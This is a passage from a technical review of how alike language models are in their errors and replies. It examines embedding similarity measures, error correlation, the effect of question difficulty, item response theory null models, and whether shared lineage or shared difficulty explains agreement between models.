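The best-known use of embeddings for this purpose is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. When the request was for a metaphor about time, the study reported just two visible clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) instead found one dominant image with a long tail of others. It also objected to the original study's null model, which compared replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will look similar by that standard. Among pairs of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had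 a similarity above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as convergence. The reassessment leaves open whether models are as homogeneous as the original study suggested.

The same caution applies to Fortier and colleagues' similarity averages. Their counts of rivers and photographs are safer because they don't depend on an embedding.

An embedding score also depends on which embedding model produced it. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained to capture meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one trained to capture style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models' essays were therefore about as varied as people's in content but much more uniform in style.

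The result also depends on how the embeddings are summarised. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied two published methods to the same ideas from people and models, and compared the results with those from sorting the ideas into categories. The first method links ideas whose similarity passes a threshold and counts the resulting groups. It gave a smaller gap in diversity between people and models than any of the category-based measures. The second method compares each idea with the average of the rest, and it gave a gap 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the category-based ones.

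In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such summaries on collections in which they varied the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used summary, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Because it is an average, it can be the same for replies that form two tight groups far apart as for replies that are all moderately different.

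Even a good summary leaves the similarity score hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that average cosine similarity fell by 0.2 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it was largely unclear what this meant for a reader. When the paper counted the distinct claims in the replies, it found that GPT-5's replies had more than five times the effective diversity of GPT-4o's.

### Wording, ideas and errors

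Two replies can share their wording, their ideas or their errors, and a measure of one is often a poor measure of the others. The difference is clear in mathematics, where a problem may have several valid solutions. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions took the same approach, then scored the pairs by overlap in two-word sequences and by embedding distance. By both scores, two solutions with the same approach were sometimes less similar than two with different approaches. Correct solutions to the same problem typically share 61% of their words whatever the method, while rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ changes the text but not the method. A language model asked to group solutions by approach matched the human labels 85% of the time, about as often as the human judges had agreed with each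 other. This makes it a reasonable tool, although a judge related to one of the models being compared might not be neutral.

Models can also give the same answer without making an error. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all the answers, and oak made up 94% when the request was for a tree. This conformity can be detected without embeddings, but it isn't shared error, because oak is a correct answer.

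Tieman and Markou tested whether similarity in open-ended text predicts shared errors, and found that the result depended on the embedding model used to measure similarity. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the fifth of pairs whose replies were closest in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as the fifth whose replies were furthest apart (chance-corrected scores of 0.141 and 0.139). With two stronger embedding models, the closest fifth shared more wrong answers than the furthest fifth (0.165 against 0.111 with one model, and 0.177 against 0.092 with the other).

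They got a steadier result from a measure that ignores meaning. It relies on file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two replies compress better together than apart, they share patterns. The researchers shuffled the bytes of each reply to estimate the score that length and character counts alone would predict, and subtracted it. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, though, so the measure can't replace a direct count of shared errors.

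Shared mistakes are harder to count in open text. Goel and colleagues kept to multiple choice partly because methods for comparing free text are sensitive to style. An obvious approach would be to split each reply into separate claims, check each one, and record the false claims that both models make. The measures for multiple choice would then mostly apply, but if a model checks the claims, it may share the mistakes it is checking for.

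### Controls

Both models should get exactly the same prompt, including any standing instructions and the required answer format, because small differences can have large effects. Parikh asked 45 models to endorse one of two defensible choices, and found that ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement with the choice by 25 percentage points on average. If one model saw the first wording and the other saw the second, they would look less alike than they are. A single wording may also be unrepresentative, so it is better to use several. Both models should be queried at about the same time, because providers update their models without notice.

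Answers that the scoring program can't read need their own category. If they were marked wrong, two models that give a number instead of the option's letter, a habit Harmon and colleagues noticed, would appear to fail together for a reason unrelated to knowledge.

Most models answer with some randomness, so it helps to ask each question several times and measure how often a model agrees with itself. If a model chooses one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two of its answers match only $0.36 + 0.16 = 52\%$ of the time, and an exact copy would match it at the same rate. A model that always picks the first option would match it 60% of the time. Agreement between two models can therefore exceed one model's agreement with itself, even without measurement error.

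Comparing a model's replies with each other also provides a baseline for embedding scores. In Tieman and Markou's data, the average distance in meaning between two replies by the same model to the same prompt was 0.197, while the typical distance between two models' replies was about 0.31. Different models were therefore more alike than 0.31 alone might suggest, though their replies still differed more than two replies from the same model.

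Each of these scores is an estimate from a limited set of questions. Klein and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to find its margin of error. For the table above, this means drawing 1,000 questions from the original 1,000 with replacement, keeping A's and B's answers to each question together, and recomputing the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval, which should be about 0.56 to 0.69 for error consistency and 0.73 to 0.87 for agreement when both are wrong. With 100 questions in the same proportions, error consistency could range from 0.43 to 0.82. When Klein and colleagues computed intervals for a well-known ranking of 52 image models by their similarity to people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

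These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A claim about models in general, such as that newer ones are more alike, must also account for uncertainty from the choice of models. Thirty-eight models form 703 pairs, but a single unusual model affects 37 of them. Tieman and Markou resampled whole models for this reason.

Error consistency corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. If A is right on 95% of questions and B on 80%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 15% of questions, so error consistency can't exceed 0.35 even if B misses every question A misses. The limit for phi is 0.46. If only one model is perfect, error consistency is 0, and if both are, it is undefined. A low score between a strong model and a weak one is therefore weak evidence of independence. The best comparisons are between pairs of models with similar accuracies. Klein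 and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 questions on which the systems score about 75%, and no more than 90%.

That advice is hard to follow with strong models and older benchmarks. If two models are each 98% accurate and have a phi of 0.625, they both fail on about 13 questions in 1,000, so collecting the 140 joint failures of the worked example would take about 11,000 questions. Several of Tieman and Markou's benchmarks were too easy for the stronger models, and they think this weakened the associations they found. They left GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, out of the analysis of five-model groups because too few groups had enough joint failures.

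High accuracy also makes flawed answer keys much more damaging. If the key to a question is wrong and both models know the right answer, the scoring program records two identical mistakes. Suppose two independent models are truly right on 98% of questions, and the key is wrong on 30 questions in 1,000, all of which both models answer correctly. The program will then record about 30 joint failures, of which fewer than one is real. Phi would be 0.60, and the models would give the same answer on 99% of the questions where both are marked wrong, even though their real errors are independent.

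The remedy is to check the answer key against an outside source before computing similarity, starting with the questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Deleting all of those questions instead would also remove the shared errors that the comparison is meant to find.

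## How much more alike are related models than unrelated ones?

In most studies, related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones. But unrelated models already share so many that the difference is often small.

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same questions. From Hugging Face's leaderboard, they took the 500 most accurate models and dropped those without usable records. They then kept every model from a major developer and at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. This left 349 models, compared on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, added 71 models from 15 companies and 14,042 four-option questions.

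The average agreement rates given earlier come from these data. They were 0.423 on Hugging Face (0.127 expected by chance) and 0.60 on HELM (0.33 expected by chance). Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more than chance would predict, so the excess agreement is not limited to related models.

To see what relatedness adds, the researchers fitted a regression, which predicts each pair's agreement as a sum of contributions. For Hugging Face, leaving out the terms for size and model generation, it is

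$$\text{agreement} \approx 0.398 + 0.076\,s_{\text{arch}} + 0.066\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.014\,z_1 + 0.013\,z_2 + 0.023\,z_1 z_2 .$$

Here $s_{\text{arch}}$ is 1 if the two models have the same architecture and 0 if not, $s_{\text{comp}}$ is 1 if they come from the same company and 0 if not, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations from the average. Two average models with different architectures and from different companies are therefore predicted to agree on about 40% of their joint errors, compared with 54% if they share both architecture and company.

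Two models can share an architecture label without sharing weights, because the label names a design, such as Llama's arrangement of layers, that a company can use for a model it trains from scratch. The 0.076 is therefore an average over pairs fine-tuned from the same base and pairs that share only a design, and the effect of shared weights is probably larger. The published standard errors, about 0.001 for architecture, are too small because the regression treats all 60,726 pairs as independent, although each model appears in 348 of them.

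Individual pairs can be far above these averages. On HELM, two Llama models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. One handles images and seems to be built on the other, which handles only text, so high agreement is expected. The rate was even higher, at 99.87%, for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong answers on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. One product may have run on the other's model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one set of answers under two names, but the agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

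### Accurate models agree across companies

In a regression on HELM, two models' predicted agreement rises by only 0.022 if they come from the same company. It rises by 0.136 if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, whether or not they come from the same company. This complicates the lineage account, because a customer who picks the best model from each of three companies is also picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

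The Hugging Face result is less clear-cut. The same gain in accuracy adds 0.050 there, less than a shared architecture adds. Two models that are each one standard deviation worse than average agree about as much as an average pair, while a strong model paired with a weak one falls 0.022 below the average pair. So the pattern on that leaderboard partly reflects agreement between models of similar accuracy, whether good or bad.

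Goel and colleagues looked for the same trend with CAPA, their chance-corrected score. They took 130 official models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and averaged each model's similarity to the others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer so that distillation or continued training within a company couldn't produce the result. Similarity still rose strongly with accuracy, on two sets of questions and within their separate subject categories. This only partly confirms Kim and colleagues, since both studies used the same leaderboard. Leaving out pairs from one developer also doesn't remove models that one company distilled from another's. (Whether hard questions produce the trend is a matter for the next section.)

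At least one result points in the opposite direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave each model a deviation score on each of 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12, while those of eight weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. With 62 tasks, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a range from about −0.13 to 0.36, but even the top of that range is low. So high accuracy doesn't force models to fail together on every kind of task.

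### Models released in 2026

The models tested by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues are now old. Chen (2026) tested 15 newer ones from nine companies in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. On a mixture of four fairly easy tests, error correlation (phi) averaged 0.528 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.459 for pairs from different companies. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had more than one model in the set, with three each, so the same-company averages are based on nine pairs.

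The gap was wider for models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 of these and found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined how much the difference between related and unrelated models matters in practice. They tested 15 open models from five families on a list of true and false claims. For the family comparison they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true. With one kind of probe, error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them; with another, it was 0.42 and 0.35. Yet the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted was nearly the same within and across families. It was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first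 kind of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second.

The definition of phi explains this. For two models that accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it rearranges to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \phi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Only the second term depends on the correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. At $\phi = 0.36$, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims, and at 0.26, the same 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model is replaced with a related model that accepts only 15%, the overlap falls to 8.1%. A slightly more accurate related model can therefore be as useful a check as an unrelated one.

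Two studies found no family effect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between models, and were not distinguishably more alike within a family than across families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from another family was expected to make more independent errors, but a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model erred more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes. That is a single comparison, but it is the one a customer seeking a second opinion would make.

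### Open-ended replies and forecasts

*Artificial Hivemind* reported that unrelated models give similar replies even when they write freely, which leaves more room to differ than multiple-choice tests do. The average embedding similarity between different models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, though both pairs are from different companies and have no declared common base. Among all 25 models' pooled replies to each request, the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average.

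Both figures are less striking when compared with a proper baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that replies expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about where the reported range begins, because they answer the same prompt. If replies didn't differ by model, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models, so the reported eight is closer to what we would expect if each model had its own style. The paper also found that pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But those original pairs were repeated replies from a single model, so they are stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models resemble each other.

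*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure, a score of 1 means that two models' replies are as close as two replies from one model, and 0 means that they are as far apart as randomly paired replies. Different models expressed similar content in their own words. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, the highest of all the measures, while overlap in word sequences scored 0.341 and similarity in how replies open scored only 0.115.

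Fifteen of the models came from five families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026, which let the researchers track changes over time. Replies from the same model grew closer on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. This is compatible with the trend in shared mistakes, which relates errors to accuracy rather than wording to release date, but it is evidence against the idea that models are converging in every respect. In Parikh's study of one-word answers, later Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok models mostly chose more conventional words than earlier ones, though the newest flagships partly reversed this.

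Forecasting errors seem at first to be the strongest evidence that models are alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the average stayed about the same after Spiro dropped questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

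The correlation is hard to interpret, though, because of how Spiro defines an error: the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Both models' errors on a question then contain the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters pick every probability at random between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of $1/4$ and each forecast a variance of $1/12$, so their errors correlate at

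$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75,$$

although the forecasters share nothing. Forecasters who know something would get a lower figure from this effect, but probably still one well above zero. A fair comparison would need human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions, computed in the same way. The models did all lean in one direction, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlations are.

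### Why unrelated models resemble one another

**Shared text.** Developers pretrain on many of the same public web pages, so several models can learn the same common misconception or cliché separately. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different makers on the features of 300 writing systems. Their accuracy varied in different ways, but they leaned the same way on the same features. The study attributes this to the written record they all learned from. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 across five topics between the models' biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. Five topics are too few to rely on, but the result is consistent with models getting biases from human text. People have also long used the river metaphor for time, so models that use it constantly may be reproducing what people write.

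Parikh's results in other languages support the same conclusion. Models that choose "serendipity" in English don't choose its translation in other languages. They usually choose the word for "sky" in seven Indic languages and the word for "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic. This suggests that they learned each preference from text in that language. But Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary check that how often something occurs in pretraining text does not by itself predict what models converge on.

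**Similar post-training** may make unrelated models more alike, since companies turn base models into assistants with similar kinds of examples and rewards. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy more strongly among instruction-tuned models, which is some evidence for this explanation. Post-training also narrows what a model produces. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten replies from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into an average of 9.3 groups by meaning, while ten from the assistant version fell into 3.6. The Llama and Mistral assistants in the same test still produced more than seven groups, so the narrowing depends heavily on the post-training recipe. It also makes two models alike only if they narrow towards the same replies. Qiu and colleagues found that each model acquires its own conventions during supervised fine-tuning, which would make models easier to tell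 apart.

Some apparently unrelated models may have learned from the same chatbot. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions contamination by synthetic data as a possible cause of similarity between models. Tieman and Markou found little diversity among 38 models from 20 providers and suspect distillation, along with similar data and training methods, but they call this an intuition. Neither study measured how much learning from the same chatbot contributes to the similarity. Comparing models pretrained before chatbot text was common with later ones would mix the effect of that text with the effect of accuracy, because the older models are also less accurate.

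**Convergent representations.** Kim and colleagues cite work showing that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's, and suggest that models may be arriving at similar internal descriptions of the world. Gorbett and colleagues' probes are consistent with this. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' text (0.28 against 0.25), so the similarity extends beyond wording. I think convergence is more a result of the other explanations than an alternative to them, since something must cause it.

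Models that had learned accurate facts about the world would agree on right answers, but their agreement on wrong answers must have another cause, such as misleading training text. Architecture is probably a minor factor, because Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not add much diversity.

Models can also agree because of how a question is built. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found a preference for particular letters regardless of the answers beside them, but most of that pattern came from one small Llama model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that every model answers with D although the answer key lists B. The key may be wrong.

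### How much of the likeness descent can explain

The next table compares related and unrelated pairs of models. Related models share a company and architecture for Hugging Face, a company for HELM, and a company or model family in the other rows. The figures for Kim and colleagues are the regression's predictions for models of average accuracy, minus the chance level. The other figures are error correlations.

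| Study | Related | Unrelated | Unrelated as a share of related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 0.413 | 0.271 | 66% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 0.290 | 0.268 | 93% |
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.528 | 0.459 | 87% |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 | 95% |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 83% |

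By this measure, relatedness accounts for between 5% and 34% of the similarity between two related models. It accounts for less across a whole population, because most pairs are unrelated. On Hugging Face, average agreement is 0.423, which is 0.025 above the regression's estimate for unrelated pairs. That difference is about 8% of the gap between average agreement and agreement by chance.

These family labels are loose, and close relatives have more in common. The two Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors. For two unrelated models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the HELM regression predicts 74% agreement. Chance agreement is 33%, and the unrelated pair's agreement above that level is over 60% of the Llamas'. The ratio is similar in the estimation study, which compared different models with exact copies, the closest possible relatives. Errors correlated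 at 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and at 0.59 between different models, which is about 65% as high.

So declared lineage seems to explain roughly a third of the similarity between the most closely related models, and much less of the similarity between models that only share a developer. The true share could be higher, because some pairs that these studies count as unrelated may have been trained on the same teacher model's outputs.

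## Is high agreement a sign of shared descent or of shared difficulty?

Two models with nothing in common will still tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and two independent models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. They should fail together on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which makes 250 joint failures. If we ignored difficulty and used only each model's overall error rate of 40%, we would expect 160.

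If both models have the same chance $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ is the average of those chances, their error correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The correlation across the whole test is $0.09/0.24 = 0.375$, although the correlation within each half is zero. Chen's average correlation for models from different companies on MMLU-Pro was 0.380, so a mixture of easy and hard questions could produce a correlation of that size on its own.

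Difficulty can also make better models look more alike. If two independent models each get 60% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, phi is 0.17. For two stronger models that each get 100% and 60%, it is 0.25. So difficulty might explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. But greater accuracy doesn't always raise phi, which falls to 0.05 for two models that each get 100% and 90%.

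### Adjusting for difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, estimates the difficulty of each question from the test-takers' answers. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ gets question $i$ right satisfies

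$$\log \frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's easiness. In the example above, the left-hand side is 2.20 for the easy questions and −0.85 for the hard ones. A model with one more unit of ability would get about 96% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones right.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used a slightly richer version to re-examine the evidence that models are alike:

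$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ gets question $i$ right and 0 if not, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The number $a_i$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $d_i$ is its easiness. Under the null model, the models' results are independent given these numbers.

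After estimating ability and difficulty, they computed a residual for each answer, $R_{ij} = Y_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}$, where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of a correct answer. They subtracted each model's average residual and correlated the results for every pair of models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict. Shared failures count for more on easy questions. If both models fail a question that each had a 0.9 probability of answering correctly, their residuals are −0.9 each and the product is 0.81. If the probability was 0.3, the residuals are −0.3 each and the product is only 0.09.

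Jo and colleagues applied this method to 72 models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, both of which Kim and colleagues had also used. They compared four null models, three of which ignored difficulty: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, and an item response model in which every question was equally hard. With the fourth, which let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result was much the same whether the researchers scored whole questions or each answer option separately.

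Part of this drop is arithmetic. If the fit gives each question its own easiness, it can match the number of models that get the question right, and the residuals for that question then add up to zero. (This is exact for the logistic version without penalties, and approximate for the version that Jo and colleagues used.) Squaring the sum gives

$$0 = \Big(\sum_j R_{ij}\Big)^2 = \sum_j R_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j \ne \ell} R_{ij} R_{i\ell}.$$

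The first term on the right can't be negative, so the second can't be positive. If the residuals of $m$ models have equal variance, the average correlation between pairs is $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.014 for 72 models, however alike the models are. Residual correlations can therefore show which pairs are more alike than the typical pair in the data, but not whether the typical pair is alike.

### Why a population of relatives looks independent

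The same arithmetic makes it hard to detect similarity among related models. Suppose every model in the data descends from Alder, the invented base model, and they all fail questions on maritime law because Alder has a gap in its knowledge there. Those questions then get a very high estimated difficulty, which predicts the failures almost perfectly, so the residuals are close to zero and no correlation remains. If forty unrelated models join the data and most of them get these questions right, the estimated difficulty falls and no longer fully explains the failures of Alder's descendants.

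Jo and colleagues saw this happen on HELM. When they fitted the item response model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models looked like noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training. The correlations among the OpenAI models rose as they added other companies' models. Many questions had appeared extremely easy or extremely hard with only OpenAI models in the data, but the difficulty estimates spread out more evenly with more varied models.

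The researchers repeated the experiment with small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, where they could control how the models differed. Forty random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) seemed uncorrelated when analyzed on their own. Their correlations rose as the researchers added two logistic regressions, then 15 small neural networks, and finally 25 artificial models that were equally likely to be right on every case. The effect of the artificial models is harder to interpret because they make the estimated difficulties of the cases more alike. The fit then no longer allows fully for hard cases, so even independent classifiers might begin to look correlated. The outside models need to be real ones that have trouble with the same cases for independent reasons.

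The researchers also proved that variety among models and questions narrows the range of abilities and difficulties that fit the data. They measured this heterogeneity, $h$, by how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least. If the probabilities predicted by two nearby sets of estimates differ in total by at most $\varepsilon$, the abilities and difficulties differ by at most about $C\varepsilon/\sqrt{h}$, for some constant $C$, apart from changes that don't affect the predictions. When $h$ is small, very different estimates of question difficulty fit the data about equally well, and they may imply different residual correlations.

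HELM's low residual correlations therefore have two possible explanations. Its models may have little in common beyond doing badly on the same hard questions, or they may have so much in common that their shared errors make questions look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't show which explanation is right.

### A null model that can explain anything

A null model can account for factors other than difficulty. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough null model can reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers while treating the models being compared as independent.

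Their proof sorts questions by outcome. For Birch and Cedar, the two products fine-tuned from Alder, there are four kinds of question: those both get right, those only Birch gets right, those only Cedar gets right and those both get wrong. Within each kind, both results are certain. They are therefore statistically independent, since knowing one adds no information about the other. With $m$ models there are at most $2^m$ kinds of question, and the same argument applies.

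The theorem works equally well for two exact copies of one model, with just two kinds of question, so it doesn't show that models are independent in any sense that would reassure a customer. It treats "questions these products fail together" as a property of the questions. A table of right and wrong answers therefore can't settle on its own whether agreement comes from shared descent or shared difficulty. The analyst has to decide which properties of a question may explain agreement without shared descent. A null model limited to those properties can still fail to fit the data, which is evidence against it.

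Independent answers to a fixed prompt reveal little about whether models share a lineage. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which researchers called eight language-model classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. The classifiers' answers were correlated across prompts but independent for a fixed prompt. Only one of the 20 prompts failed the independence test, about what chance would produce. But two copies of the same model would also pass, because once the prompt is fixed, the only variation left comes from sampling, and each call draws its own random numbers.

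Jo and colleagues also showed that a more flexible null model leaves less correlation unexplained. They gave each model several abilities instead of one, and each question a separate weight for each ability. As they raised the number of abilities from 1 to 64, the residual correlations on both leaderboards shrank towards zero. For HELM, 64 abilities is nearly one for each of the 72 models, so the fit can easily treat individual models' quirks as abilities.

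### Clusters of models by origin

The fit was more informative with only two abilities. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed accuracy, while on Hugging Face the models formed two clusters that were largely unrelated to accuracy.

The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as their contributors, families and development methods. Jo and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy on different types of question and found no support for the idea that one cluster was better at, say, mathematics and the other at reading. An analyst who treated the second "ability" as a legitimate skill would have dismissed the similarity that a study of lineage is meant to detect. Jo and colleagues therefore rejected the two-ability model as a null for this leaderboard and concluded that the leaderboard does contain some monoculture. They judged the match with origins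 mostly from plots, so they can't say how much of the clustering comes from inherited weights.

Some questions about monoculture need no null model. For example, we can find out whether every available model rejects the same person by counting. Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, examined this in 50 language models, both open and commercial, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. They compared two accounts of what happens when many institutions use machine learning. In one, all the models behave like a single model. In the other, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions so often that decisions become arbitrary. They found some support for each. The models were similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

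Models can make similar errors even if almost no one is rejected by all 50 of them, because a single acceptance is enough to prevent that outcome. Suppose that 10% of qualified applicants have unusual records, that each model wrongly rejects these applicants 80% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time, and that the models are otherwise independent. The error correlation between any two models is then 0.31. All 50 would reject only about one qualified applicant in 700,000, but five models would all reject 3.3% of them, compared with 0.014% if each model made the same number of errors at random. Someone who applies to five employers could therefore face a serious risk of being rejected by all five, even where rejection by every model is almost unknown.

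### Comparing relatives with equally accurate strangers

Because residual correlations show only relative likeness, it makes sense to test for shared lineage by checking whether related models are more alike than unrelated models of the same quality on the same questions. Difficulty affects both groups, so most of its effect cancels out.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, made such a comparison for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much a company could gain by testing many variants in private and submitting the best, which depends on how alike the variants are. In their model, the score of variant $v$ in family $p$ is

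$$S_{pv} = \mu_{pv} + \sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z + \sqrt{\rho_w - \rho_b}\,F_p + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\;\varepsilon_v.$$

Here $\mu_{pv}$ is the variant's true level, $Z$ is the luck of getting an easy or hard set of questions, $F_p$ is luck shared by the family, and $\varepsilon_v$ is luck specific to the variant. Scores within a family correlate at $\rho_w$ and scores from different families at $\rho_b$, so sharing a family adds $\rho_w - \rho_b$ to the correlation.

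They estimated these correlations for 12 families on an older Hugging Face leaderboard, each with a single maker and base model. The median correlation was 0.707 within a family and 0.500 between models from different providers. Matching the models for accuracy raised the correlation between providers to 0.601. The gap therefore fell from about 0.21 to 0.11, so about half of the apparent effect of descent came from models in the same family having similar accuracy. About 85% of the correlation within a family also appears between equally accurate models from different providers. Under Yang and Chen's formula, all of that counts as shared difficulty, but it would also include any errors that unrelated models learned from the same web pages.

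The figures also depend on how one combines different tests. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which covers many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. The correlation between siblings was 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the questions gave about 0.89, because MMLU has ten times as many. Weighting the two tests equally gave 0.46, because the score on the smaller test is noisier and dominates the variation. Treating each MMLU subject as a block, rather than its questions as separate draws, raised the equal-weight figure to 0.92. A study of lineage should therefore report each test separately before combining them.

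The type of fine-tuning matters too. When the two tests are weighted equally, median correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.58 for siblings that Yang and Chen made by imitation training, while the median was 0.81 for siblings made by preference training. The preference-trained siblings had moved less from their base, which fits the earlier evidence that preference training changes fewer weights. Labeling both kinds "same family" would hide this difference.

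### Estimating difficulty from outsiders

Matching on accuracy doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, since two pairs with the same accuracy may find different questions hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimated difficulty question by question, from models outside the pair they were testing. With $M$ models, the difficulty of question $t$ for the pair $i$ and $j$ is

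$$d_t = \frac{\text{number of the other models that fail question } t}{M-2}.$$

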